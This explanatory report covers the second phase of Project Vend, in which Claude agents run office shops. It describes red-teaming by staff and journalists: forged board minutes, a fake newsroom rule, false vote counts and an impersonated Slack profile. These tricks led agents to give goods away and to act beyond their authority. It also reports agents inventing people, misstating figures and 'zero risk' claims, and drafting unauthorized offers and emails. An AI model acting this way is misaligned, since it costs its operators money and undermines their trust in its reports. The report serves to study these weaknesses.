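# Project Vend phase two: Anthropic and Andon Labs' Claude agents running an office shop

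## The office shop and how it was rebuilt for the second phase

Project Vend is an experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, put Claude in charge of small shops in its offices. Employees bought snacks, drinks and made-to-order goods from an AI shopkeeper, which chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and answered customers. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, built the hardware and software and restocked the shelves. The first phase, in spring 2025, lost money. For the second, the two companies switched to newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools and added two more AI agents. Loss-making weeks then became rare. The main account of the second phase is Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published on December 18, 2025.

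The shopkeeper, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, is an agent, a language model that works in a loop and uses tools to act over many steps without a person dictating each one. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest form of this loop. The model receives its task and a record of what has happened so far, then calls a tool, such as a web search or an email program. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the record, and the model takes its next turn. Everything around the model, including its instructions, tools, memory and links to other systems, is usually called scaffolding. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and a shop that trades for weeks produces far more than that, so the agent keeps notes and looks things up.

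### From a simulated vending machine to a real one

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson founded Andon Labs, whose early work included unpublished tests of dangerous capabilities for Anthropic, one of its first customers. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview from 2026, Backlund traced the vending machines to early 2025, when people had begun to talk about companies with one employee or none. The founders wanted a public test of how well an agent could run a business, and a vending machine was about the simplest business they could think of. Each task is easy, but it is hard for a model to keep doing all of them sensibly for months.

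Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson released in February 2025, simulates a vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a machine with twelve slots. It searches the web for products and wholesalers and orders by email. A second language model writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each firm. The program calculates sales from each product's reference price and price elasticity (how sharply demand falls as the price rises), then adjusts for the weekday, month and weather. Each run's score is the agent's net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold stock at wholesale cost.

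The best model in their comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about $2,218 over five runs, against $844 for the one human who tried the task. But every model had runs that fell apart. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the model tried to stock goods that had not arrived yet, announced that the business was closed and then, when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, tried to report the charge to the FBI. (Andon Labs has since retired this version in favor of a year-long simulation, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*.)

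Vending-Bench simulated its customers with a formula, so they couldn't haggle or ask for items that weren't in stock. Petersson told Latent Space that a real machine sounded fun and perhaps scientifically useful, but would probably be vandalized in a public place. So the founders pitched the idea to the people they already worked with at Anthropic, who offered them space. Anthropic was interested because it thought the economic usefulness of models depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without a person stepping in. It made this argument in its report on the first phase, published on June 27, 2025, which has the same main title as the later *Project Vend* (2025). Petersson recalled that the first version of the shop took about three days to build, because almost all the code came from Vending-Bench, with the simulated parts replaced.

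### The first phase

Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Under its instructions, Claudius owned the machine, had to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee and answer questions for free. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

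Backlund and Petersson had expected Claudius to watch which snacks sold and adjust the stock. They had not designed the shop for special orders, but employees requested them over Slack and Claudius agreed. Petersson said the founders had wanted an entrepreneur that would stock a requested item only if several other people asked for it too, but had ended up with an assistant that ordered whatever anyone wanted.

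One employee asked, half in jest, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost, and the shop's value fell most steeply when it bought a large batch and sold them at a loss. Anthropic also listed many smaller errors. Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free. When it was offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up on the payment app Venmo.

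The strangest episode ran from March 31 to April 1, 2025. Claudius referred to a conversation with Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also wrote that it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. The claims stopped when Claudius realized it was April 1 and recorded an imaginary meeting in which security staff had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic never established what caused it.

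The ordinary business mistakes looked easier to fix. Anthropic attributed many of them to insufficient scaffolding, and speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to agree to requests. The company suggested stronger instructions, better search tools and a customer database. The second phase implemented most of these suggestions.

### One order through the rebuilt shop

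In an example from Anthropic's video about the project, an employee asks Claudius on Slack for Swedish candy. Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business* transcribes the video.

In the original setup, a single running agent read every message. With ten conversations open at once, it had to jump between half-finished orders, and Backlund told Latent Space that customers got poor service as a result. The rebuilt Claudius runs as parallel branches of the same agent, each following its own Slack thread, so each branch's context window is mostly about that conversation. The branches share a bit of memory, and customers still feel they are dealing with one shopkeeper, but each branch presumably sees less of what the rest of the shop is doing.

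A database can fill some of that gap. Anthropic gave Claudius a customer relationship management (CRM) system, software that sales departments use to track customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. Claudius could now keep a permanent record of promises and late shipments instead of relying on its own notes.

Claudius then had to find the candy and quote a price. In the first phase it could only run searches, but now it could use a web browser to read prices and delivery terms on suppliers' sites and compare suppliers. Its instructions required it to check both the cost and the delivery time before quoting either. For goods already in stock, the inventory system always displayed what Claudius had paid, a simple change that Anthropic made to reduce sales at a loss. Two other agents took over part of the work. Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts, and Seymour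 Cash, the shop's AI chief executive, set Claudius targets and ruled on its financial decisions. Not everyone was happy with the resulting prices, and in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, one employee complains on Slack of having spent $15 on 120 grams of Swedish Fish.

If the employee accepts the quote, Claudius can send a payment link, another of the new tools, and collect the money before it orders anything. In the video the customer pays at pickup, so both options seem to have existed. Anthropic's reason for the links was that some customers might not pay. The risk is greatest with the odd, specific items Anthropic's staff liked to request, which a shop can't easily sell to anyone else.

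Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything, because Anthropic deliberately gave it no payment interface. CBS News likewise reported that people reviewed its purchase requests and stepped in when it got stuck. Andon Labs followed the same rule in its work for other companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explained that the company would keep a human in the loop for high-stakes actions until it was certain that the models and its own controls could withstand manipulation. That final human check had already stopped a sale to customers who were impersonating an Andon Labs employee.

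The rule limited what Claudius could spend without anyone noticing. It did much less to prevent unprofitable sales, because Claudius still set the selling price and could lose money on a purchase that had passed review. The restriction was not permanent, and by the time of the 2026 interview, according to Backlund, the agents could check out on sites like Amazon themselves.

Once the wholesaler has shipped the candy, Claudius asks Andon Labs for physical help. Someone picks up the package, brings it to the office and loads it into the machine, and Claudius messages the employee to collect it. This process can take days. Anthropic added a tool that let Claudius set reminders for itself, and another that let it gather feedback by creating Google Forms and reading the answers.

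The machine was also larger. Backlund described a newer design with drawers and extra space for the strange things people order. In late 2025, Andon Labs set up a shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Joanna Stern's Journal article, which To Vima republished, described a cabinet with a very large fridge bolted to the side and a touch-screen kiosk. It had no door locks or sensors, and customers paid on the honor system. Stern received the deliveries, stocked the shelves and logged the contents by hand. Without sensors, Claudius depended on people's records to track its stock and could not detect when someone took an item without paying.

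### Newer models, more locations and the same lack of defenses

Sonnet 4.0 replaced Sonnet 3.7 for the second phase, and Sonnet 4.5 later replaced Sonnet 4.0. Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius.

Anthropic's employees outside San Francisco had felt left out, so Claudius opened shops in the New York and London offices. San Francisco also got a second machine. Anthropic conceded that a cynic might question international expansion by a business that was only a few months old and could not yet reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

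Meanwhile, Andon Labs was expanding independently. By late August 2025 it had installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. The machines ran on six language models, some of them from Anthropic's competitors. Andon Labs' safety report draws on all of these sites and conceals the identities of the people involved, so an incident in it did not necessarily happen at Anthropic or involve a Claude model. However, the behavior it describes is much like that in Anthropic's report, and some of its examples carry the name Vendings and Stuff, which Claudius chose for its business.

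After the first phase, Anthropic had raised the possibility of training a model specifically for business through reinforcement learning, which would reward sound decisions and discourage selling heavy metals at a loss. It did not do this for the second phase, so Claudius was still a general-purpose Claude with different instructions and more tools. Anthropic also added no new defenses against manipulation, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen messages for attempts to get a model to break its rules. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, told Stern that the model in the newsroom had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic offers to its users. The second phase is therefore a fair test of what better models and scaffolding can do for a shop whose customers are free to try anything. It is weaker evidence about how well a commercial product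 would withstand such customers, because a company would presumably add more protections before selling one.

Anthropic cautioned that the before-and-after comparison has no clean dividing line, because work on the setup never stopped. Its chart of the shop's performance marks the arrival of the CRM, the second San Francisco machine and the new cities as separate events. Models, tools, instructions and locations all changed over the same few months, and there was no unaltered shop for comparison, so an upturn in profits can't be attributed to any one change from the timing alone.

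## What made the business perform better

### The financial results

The upturn appears most clearly in a chart of weekly profits that Anthropic published for all its locations combined. As The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* read the chart, the shop lost heavily in April and May 2025 and then made a profit every week from October until the chart ends in December. Anthropic put it a little more cautiously, writing that weeks with a negative margin were "largely eliminated" as the second phase went on. (Margin is the share of a sale price left after paying for the item.)

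In Anthropic's video, which Learning Library transcribes, a speaker describes the second phase's earnings as "a modest amount of money." Anthropic did not publish total revenue or profit for either phase, or say whether its profit figures accounted for Andon Labs' labor or the cost of running the models. The chart is good evidence that Claudius stopped losing money on its trading, but it does not show whether the shop could have covered all its costs.

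Anthropic also charted the margins on the shop's 15 best-selling products. According to The Decoder's reading of the chart, the stress ball with Anthropic's logo, the most popular custom product, had a margin above 40%, while hats with the Vendings and Stuff name sold at a loss of about 50%. If that figure is a margin in the usual sense, a hat priced at $10 had cost the shop about $15. Anthropic was not entirely sure why the hats were so cheap. Tungsten cubes had caused the worst losses of the first phase, and Anthropic wrote only that some types now made a profit and others did not.

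Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 28, 2025) was much bleaker, stating that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit even though its staff intervened regularly. But the report was written a month before the run of profitable weeks began, and it also covered machines at other companies, some of them running on models from Anthropic's competitors. In November, Logan Graham told CBS News that Claudius "has lost quite a bit of money." That is also compatible with the chart, since a shop can make money for weeks without recovering its earlier losses. Anthropic did not say whether the later profits covered them.

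### Checking before quoting

In the first phase, Claudius lost money on metal cubes because it quoted prices without research, though Anthropic thought those items could have had high margins. Once Claudius had to check the price and delivery time first, it quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counted this among its most effective changes. It also gave some credit to the tools, and an instruction to check prices would be of little use to an agent that couldn't look them up.

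Researching an item before quoting a price probably helps because the agent then knows the supplier's price when it writes the quote. If a customer asks for a cube and suggests $50, an agent that answers immediately has only the customer's number to work from. Anthropic joked that it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy, and described checklists as a kind of institutional memory that keeps employees from repeating common mistakes. Checklists seem especially useful for a language model, which won't remember last week's bad deal unless its instructions or notes mention it.

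Still, a check of this kind only shows Claudius what an item costs and doesn't stop it from knowingly selling the item for less. Anthropic relied on better prompts for that, and says they helped with unwise discounts. Andon Labs' evidence on prompting is mixed. Its agents commonly gave discounts after explicit instructions not to, but reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking it to consider whether its plan was feasible could counteract a stream of exploitative requests. These reminders came from Andon Labs employees or well-meaning customers, so they depended on a person noticing that something was wrong.

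### A separate agent for merchandise

Merchandise was one of the most common requests, and Clothius had its own tools for placing a customer's image on an object. Many of its products made a decent profit. Anthropic thought Clothius worked better than the chief executive partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks.

The products may also have helped. Staff could get Coke Zero for free from the office fridge, but not personalized T-shirts, and customers can't easily compare the price of a one-off design with prices elsewhere. So some of the profit may have come from the change in products rather than from how the agents were organized.

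Clothius found a way to sell certain types of tungsten cubes at a profit, and this became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes itself. The Decoder credits the machine with making the cubes profitable, a slightly stronger claim than Anthropic's.

### Seymour Cash's targets and approvals

Petersson told Latent Space that the founders added a chief executive, Seymour Cash, because Claudius wasn't prioritizing finances. When customers asked for things for free, Claudius said yes. The founders wanted a second agent to keep track of it, so they strongly prompted Seymour Cash to be capitalistic and always put profit first.

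Seymour Cash had a tool for setting "objectives and key results," a management method that attaches measurable results to each goal. With it, Seymour Cash could tell Claudius to sell 100 items in a week, for example, or to make no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel where the two agents discussed strategy. CBS News described them negotiating there until they settled on a price to offer an employee.

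In a message that Anthropic quoted, Seymour Cash congratulated Claudius on revenue of $408.75 that day, 208% of target. Cash also set a third-quarter revenue target of $15,000, required the chief executive's approval for all financial decisions, and barred Claudius from pricing anything below a 50% margin. The target was ambitious, given that all seven of Andon Labs' machines together had sold a little over $14,000 worth of goods by late August.

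The message also gets the remaining amount wrong. Revenue so far was $2,649.20, which left $12,350.80 to reach the $15,000 target, but Seymour Cash gave the gap as $12,287.25. The $63.55 error is small, but keeping track of the money was this agent's job. Perhaps it subtracted without a calculator, or combined figures from two different times.

The shop didn't always follow the margin rule, either. A 50% margin means charging at least twice what an item cost. The hats were priced far below that, and even the stress ball fell short if The Decoder's "exceeding 40 percent" means a margin under 50%.

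Anthropic's figures are mixed on whether the chief executive, Seymour Cash, reduced generosity to customers. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many, an approval rate of about 89%.

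Discounts fell sharply even though the manager approved nearly everything. Having to ask may have stopped Claudius from offering discounts on impulse. Anthropic's description suggests another possibility, that refunds and credits took the place of discounts, which would be worse for the shop. If an item costs the shop $5 and sells for $10, a 20% discount cuts the profit from $5 to $3, but a full refund to a customer who keeps the item leaves the shop with a $5 loss.

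Anthropic gave only the proportional changes, not the starting numbers, so the net effect on the shop's finances can't be calculated. It also didn't say whether it had adjusted for growth. A busier shop with more special orders would owe more refunds even under a strict manager. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive.

### Why the manager kept agreeing

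Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour Cash was very strict at first and watched the margins closely. Then Claudius would say that a customer was in a difficult situation and ought to get a discount, and Seymour Cash would make an exception. After enough messages, the two agents would end up agreeing on whatever they were discussing.

Disobedience does not seem to have been the problem. In a deployment organized like Anthropic's shop, with two agents running daily operations under a chief executive, Andon Labs went months without seeing an operations agent try to overrule or sidestep the chief executive. Claudius had little reason to, since it usually got what it asked for.

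Anthropic attributed the failure to both agents running on the same model, so Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. A second opinion is most useful when the reviewer tends to make different mistakes. Petersson suspected instead that both agents were still helpful assistants, however hard the founders prompted them to be something else. He thought that when they talked to each other for hours, their own messages filled the context window and crowded out information from the outside world, and they drifted back toward their trained behavior.

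These two explanations suggest different remedies. If shared blind spots were the main problem, a chief executive built on another company's model should do better. If Petersson is right, another model trained to be a helpful assistant might drift in much the same way, and keeping the conversations short and full of outside information, such as sales figures, would help more. Neither company has described a trial that would distinguish between the two explanations.

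Andon Labs' report gives a small example of the problem. After a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, an operations agent announced that the idea could bring in more than $500 a month "with zero risk" and promised a proposal within two hours. A skeptical manager would have asked where the $500 figure came from, but the chief executive repeated it along with the claim of zero risk, and called the idea an "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION."

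### All-night conversations

Staff would sometimes wake up to find that Claudius and Seymour Cash had stopped discussing the shop and had talked all night in increasingly ecstatic language. In the exchange that Anthropic published, Seymour Cash writes "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" after 12 hours and 47 minutes. It claims that the business has gone from nothing to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents," although the business had reached only two. Claudius calls this the absolute pinnacle of achievement and adds a list of metrics that includes 27 notes documenting the journey.

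Petersson recalled that the founders once grouped the agents' messages by meaning, and that a language model labeled one group with words like religious, existential and transcendence. Anthropic linked the exchanges to what it calls the "spiritual bliss attractor state," which it had described when it released the Claude 4 models. The hosts of Latent Space recalled that in Anthropic's earlier tests, two copies of Claude left to talk at length began writing in emojis and phrases about silence. The tendency therefore didn't start with the shop, although the shop's setup gave it many chances to appear. The conversations also cost money, because each message used computing time without producing a sale.

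The same kind of escalation could also turn to panic. In an episode that Andon Labs calls the "nuclear payment crisis," customers were asking for refunds, which Andon Labs staff handled manually. The chief executive agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, noted that the staff had not responded for more than 30 minutes. It filled its reasoning with capitalized announcements of a payment apocalypse and the annihilation of its empire, and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks in the same style.

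Andon Labs observed that this language builds up over time as models respond to their own and each other's output. It was consistently worse between agents than with customers, perhaps because customers mostly write normal messages, which bring the conversation back to an ordinary tone. Andon Labs never saw an agent act on its talk of empires by seeking power. Its practical concern was that, in extreme cases, agents acted with such urgency that they stopped using their tools efficiently, and that their exaggerations could cause serious misunderstandings.

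Anthropic was eventually able to stop the all-night rambling, along with some of the chief executive's other problems, through more aggressive prompting.

### A better division of work under newer models

By the time of the founders' interview in June 2026, the agents were running on a newer Sonnet model and had divided the work more sensibly. Seymour Cash handled new projects, such as a mystery box it wanted to sell, and Claudius handled daily requests. Claudius had also become better at avoiding prices that were too low, so it needed less supervision. This resembles the arrangement that had already worked for Clothius, in which each agent had a different job instead of one supervising the other.

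Having the agents work together caused its own difficulties. Backlund described a purchase they were arranging, in which Seymour Cash said it would buy the item itself and ordered Claudius to step away. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't see the message in time, a mistake a human team could easily make. Its cheerful report that it had just placed the order appeared directly below the command not to. Seymour Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its orders, and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job.

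Backlund said the founders hadn't explored different arrangements of agents enough, and that their impression that the chief executive agent didn't work came from using earlier models.

### How much each change contributed

Anthropic's two accounts of the improvement differ in emphasis. In the video, a speaker says that the business stabilized after the new agents were added and their architecture changed, and that these changes seem to have reduced the losses. The written report gives much less credit to the chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, and more to the mandatory checks. The report has better evidence because it doesn't rely only on the order of events. The checks visibly changed the quotes as Anthropic intended, while the figures for Seymour Cash show that it approved most of what it was supposed to prevent.

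But neither account separates the effects of the new procedures from those of the new models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, just before the unbroken run of profitable weeks, but did not say exactly when the shop switched to it. A better model could plausibly have made a large difference by itself. Vending-Bench 2, the year-long simulation, gives every model the same simple scaffolding. On Andon Labs' September 2026 leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500, compared with about $9,600 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But upgrades don't always help that much. Claude Opus 5 averaged only about $250 more than Claude Opus 4.7, well within the variation between runs.

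Reporters at the Wall Street Journal tried both the old and the new setup, which makes their newsroom the closest thing to a comparison with the same customers. According to Stern's article, republished by To Vima, the second version was stricter for a while and then gave everything away again. That version combined Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour Cash, so either could have caused the temporary improvement. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals as its context window filled up, which would make any version look better in its first days than later. A cleaner test would run the new model with the old instructions and tools, then add the other changes one at a time.

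Anthropic said it also helped that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, and acknowledged that they had largely moved on to other tricks. Less haggling would have raised the shop's margins even if the agents had not improved.

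## How staff and journalists talked the agents into bad deals

Many of the newer tricks went well beyond haggling. Customers proposed contracts that a snack shop shouldn't sign, or claimed authority they didn't have. Anthropic treated this as red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Andon Labs wrote in August 2025 that on most days, people at every location made several attempts to fool the agents.

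### Bad bargains

A product engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius to consider a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash responded enthusiastically. The only wholesale prices it had found were $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, so it proposed a contract for 400 pounds at the midpoint of $0.65, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If the price was then above $0.65, the shop would pay the engineer the difference in cash, and if it was below, the engineer would pay the shop.

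The shop's gain or loss would therefore be 400 times the difference between $0.65 and the January price. At $0.80 a pound it would owe the engineer $60, and at $0.50 it would receive $60. If the price doubled to $1.30, it would owe $260. It could receive at most $260, if onions became free, but its possible loss had no upper limit.

A business that takes on this kind of risk normally charges for it, or removes it by agreeing on a fixed January price with a supplier. Seymour Cash asked for no fee. The contract would have been roughly fair if $0.65 was a good forecast of the January price, but Seymour Cash got that figure just by averaging the top and bottom of one supplier's price range. Its next step was to get exact quotes from both suppliers. It also suggested that the same kind of contract could work for other bulk goods.

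Neither agent saw a problem until another employee told them the contract would violate the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958. Seymour Cash then canceled the plan, apologized for "the initial overreach" and promised to stick to legal sourcing. It accepted the correction as readily as it had accepted the offer, and Anthropic did not mention either agent looking up the law. This warning helped the shop, but an agent that believes any legal claim is just as easy to mislead with a false one. A journalist later used an invented company rule to make Claudius stop charging for anything.

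The employee's legal claim is also less certain than it sounded. Anthropic wrote that the act "very specifically bans contracts of this nature." But the act's text, in the U.S. Code's *Violations, prohibition against dealings in motion picture box office receipts* (2024), prohibits making contracts for the future delivery of onions "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade," with a fine of up to $5,000. The U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture* defines a board of trade as "any organized exchange or other trading facility." A shop making a deal with one customer over Slack doesn't obviously fit that description. Grinder and Cooper (2021), in *Hold the Onions, Please!*, a short history of onion futures, also describe the act as a ban on trading them on organized exchanges.

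Seymour Cash's version of the contract also looked more like a swap, in which two parties exchange payments that depend on a price and neither has to deliver any goods. The *Agricultural Commodity Definition* (2011), a rule from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates swaps in the United States, leaves the ban on exchange trading in place but adds that "onion swaps would seem to be permissible." That remark is a cautious aside in a rule about something else, and it doesn't address who may enter into such a swap. Federal law generally limits private swaps to "eligible contract participants." An individual qualifies only with more than $10 million in investments, or more than $5 million if the swap is meant to manage a risk the person already faces. So the onion contract might have been legal under the Onion Futures Act but illegal under this limit, which nobody in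 the conversation raised. None of these texts settles whether a private deal this small would be legal.

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, at a location that Andon Labs did not identify, launched a Happy Hour in which everything cost $1, including special orders. It confirmed to one customer that this applied to a Tesla Cybertruck. Another customer, whom Andon Labs called Mark, couldn't find anything to buy and asked about paying now for a later purchase. The agent suggested $50 of store credit for $1. A third customer, Ben, then offered $1,000 for 1,000 of these credits.

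At first the agent understood this as $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been an ordinary advance payment. Ben asked it to "do the math correctly," and it agreed that he was owed $50,000 of credit. It then let Ben use $1,000 of the new credit to pay the $1,000 bill.

The $49,000 that Andon Labs called a direct loss was roughly the face value of the credit Ben had left. The shop would have lost money only when Ben spent the credit, and the loss would have depended on what the goods cost. With a balance of about $1,001, the shop could not have supplied $49,000 worth of goods. It is also unclear whether Ben paid any cash, because the agent had let him pay with credit but later described his $1,000 to Andon Labs as a "major cash injection."

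The agent sent that message after someone asked whether Happy Hour was financially viable. It estimated that the goods it had sold would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40, and asked whether to revise some orders to avoid insolvency. It eventually canceled orders made during Happy Hour. Andon Labs did not say whether these included Ben's credit, so the final loss is unknown. It was probably a small fraction of $49,000.

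The agent may have been enthusiastic partly because a customer had asked it to include a trust score and a business score in every message. It gave Ben 10 out of 10 for both. Andon Labs thought the agent was paying far more attention to these scores than to profit. If so, the customer's request had given it a new target.

Anthropic's employees also tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Anthropic did not say whether anyone succeeded. The price of gold is public, so Claudius could have checked such an offer with a single web search.

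### False votes and a copied profile

Claudius was holding a vote to name the new chief executive agent, and an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg." According to Anthropic, a colleague then told Claudius that their entire part of the organization had voted for that name, and Claudius believed this without any evidence. The colleague next proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir." Claudius then seems to have confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, because it announced that Mihir had been elected to the job. The people overseeing the project had to take back control and give the position to Seymour Cash, as they had already planned.

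Petersson told Latent Space a somewhat different story, in which a man persuaded Claudius that the vote was about who should be chief executive and that he was the best candidate. The man got his friends to vote for him, won, and resigned the next day. Petersson also said that earlier in the same vote, someone convinced Claudius that he was talking to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and that every Apple employee supported his suggestion. The suggestion gained 164,000 votes, and Claudius called this "revolutionary for democracy."

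The accounts differ on whether Claudius confused the two questions by itself or someone talked it into the mistake. They also differ on whether the human chief executive resigned or the overseers removed him, although both could have happened. Anthropic's account is probably more reliable on how the episode ended, since it appeared six months before the interview and Petersson said he didn't remember how Seymour Cash came about. In both accounts, Claudius let one person report votes for many others. Counting one vote per Slack account would have excluded the department's votes and the 164,000 from Apple, though it wouldn't have stopped a candidate from recruiting friends.

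Andon Labs reported that one of its agents had created its own board of directors and, without an election, made a trusted customer the chairman.

In another case from Andon Labs' report, some customers created a Slack profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and used it to persuade the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could not detect the false identity because the software connecting it to Slack showed it only people's names. Nobody received a laptop, since a person still had to approve the purchase.

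Andon Labs called this a scaffolding failure and conceded that better foresight could easily have prevented it. Showing the agent a unique account number next to each name would have exposed the copied name. The agent should also have been suspicious of a $5 price for laptops, whoever was asking. Even if a real employee had good reasons to change how the shop worked, selling laptops at that price would ruin it.

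### A security guard and an email to MIT

Sometimes a customer only mentioned a problem, and the agent came up with the bad idea itself. A member of Anthropic's Education team told Claudius that several people had been taking items from its fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way to find out who they were. Then it asked the employee who had reported the thefts to become its security officer, and began negotiating an hourly wage.

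Claudius offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When another employee pointed this out, and added that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, it backed down and said that the chief executive would have had to approve the job anyway. That rule was reasonable, but Claudius brought it up only after making the offer. It also seems to have accepted the report of theft without checking it. It should first have compared the stock with the sales records to see whether anything was missing.

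At one of Andon Labs' sites, a customer pretended to have a budget of $1 million and asked for new algorithms for processing language. The agent drafted an email to a partnership program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In it, the agent introduced Vendings and Stuff as a business services company developing a service to source algorithms from universities, and asked about licensing terms. No such service existed before the customer's request. The email failed human review, so MIT never received it.

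Andon Labs argued that this case showed the agents had a poor sense of their place in the world. A new employee at a snack shop would probably ask a manager before writing to a university about commercial licenses, even if the customer's budget was real.

### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

By late 2025, Anthropic's staff were making fewer attempts to break the shop, so the company asked Wall Street Journal reporters to try both the phase-one and phase-two setups in an adversarial environment it didn't control. Joanna Stern, a columnist there, had agreed to host the machine. Stern (2025) reported in the headline of *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* that the AI had lost hundreds of dollars.

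Wilkins reports in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that the test lasted three weeks. Claudius started with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. At first a person approved its orders, but later it could spend up to $80 per order without approval, a looser rule than the one in Anthropic's offices.

The reporters began with the phase-one setup, and the second version added Seymour Cash. Wilkins, however, introduces Claudius and Seymour Cash together, as if both had been there from the start.

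Claudius was strict at first, telling one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions." Then the Slack channel opened to about 70 journalists. One of them, the investigative reporter Katherine Long, exchanged about 140 messages with Claudius and convinced it to run an economic experiment called the "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All," in which everything in the machine would be free for two hours on a Monday. Claudius advertised the event as a chance to experience supply and demand without prices.

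The free period was supposed to end at 2 p.m., but Rob Barry, the Journal's director of data journalism, got Claudius to extend it. In the account quoted in FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025), Barry told Claudius that it was breaking a Journal rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The rule was fake and had no obvious connection to prices, but Claudius cut every price to zero.

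Within days, Claudius had given away nearly all its stock. *This AI Vending Machine Was Tricked Into Giving Away Everything*, a blog post that quotes Stern's article at length, describes some of the purchases. Claudius bought a PlayStation 5 after someone persuaded it that the console would be useful for "marketing purposes," then gave it away. It also ordered a live fish, which Wilkins identifies as a betta, and offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray and cigarettes.

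A PlayStation 5 costs several hundred dollars, far more than Claudius could spend on its own, so a person presumably approved the order. If so, the kind of check that had stopped the $5 MacBooks did not stop this purchase. The reviewers may have wanted to see what would happen, which would make sense in a test but would defeat the purpose of the check in a real business.

The phase-two setup did better for a while. Seymour Cash ended the free promotion, and Claudius went back to rejecting price cuts and special requests. Then Long returned with a PDF that supposedly proved the shop was a public-benefit corporation, a type of company with a legal purpose beyond profit. Its stated mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's employees. Long also supplied forged board minutes that listed people from the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended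 Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions and temporarily halted all for-profit sales.

Seymour Cash resisted briefly, then gave in, and everything was free again. In Long's forged minutes, an invented board took away Seymour Cash's powers, so Long did not have to convince the agent that free snacks were good for business. Neither agent seems to have asked Andon Labs whether the board existed. Stern thought the documents had obviously come from an AI model. Adding another agent above Seymour Cash would not have helped if customers could send forged documents to that agent too. The agents needed a way to confirm orders from their superiors through a channel that customers couldn't use.

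The experiment ended soon afterward. By then, Claudius was about $1,000 in debt according to Wilkins, somewhat more than the "hundreds of dollars" in Stern's headline. Neither figure separates the losses under the two versions, so it's unclear whether the second lost less money. The comparison was also a little unfair to the second version, because the reporters had already practiced on the first.

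## How far the agents ran the shop themselves, and why they gave in

The agents made almost all the shop's everyday business decisions, as they did at every Andon Labs site. People did the physical work, paid refunds and approved purchases. Some outgoing messages apparently needed approval too, since a review stopped the email to MIT.

People also had to reverse the agents' mistakes. The project's overseers took the chief executive's job back from Mihir, and employees talked the agents out of the onion contract and the $10-an-hour security job. Anthropic acknowledged that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support," some of it to get them out of trouble with customers.

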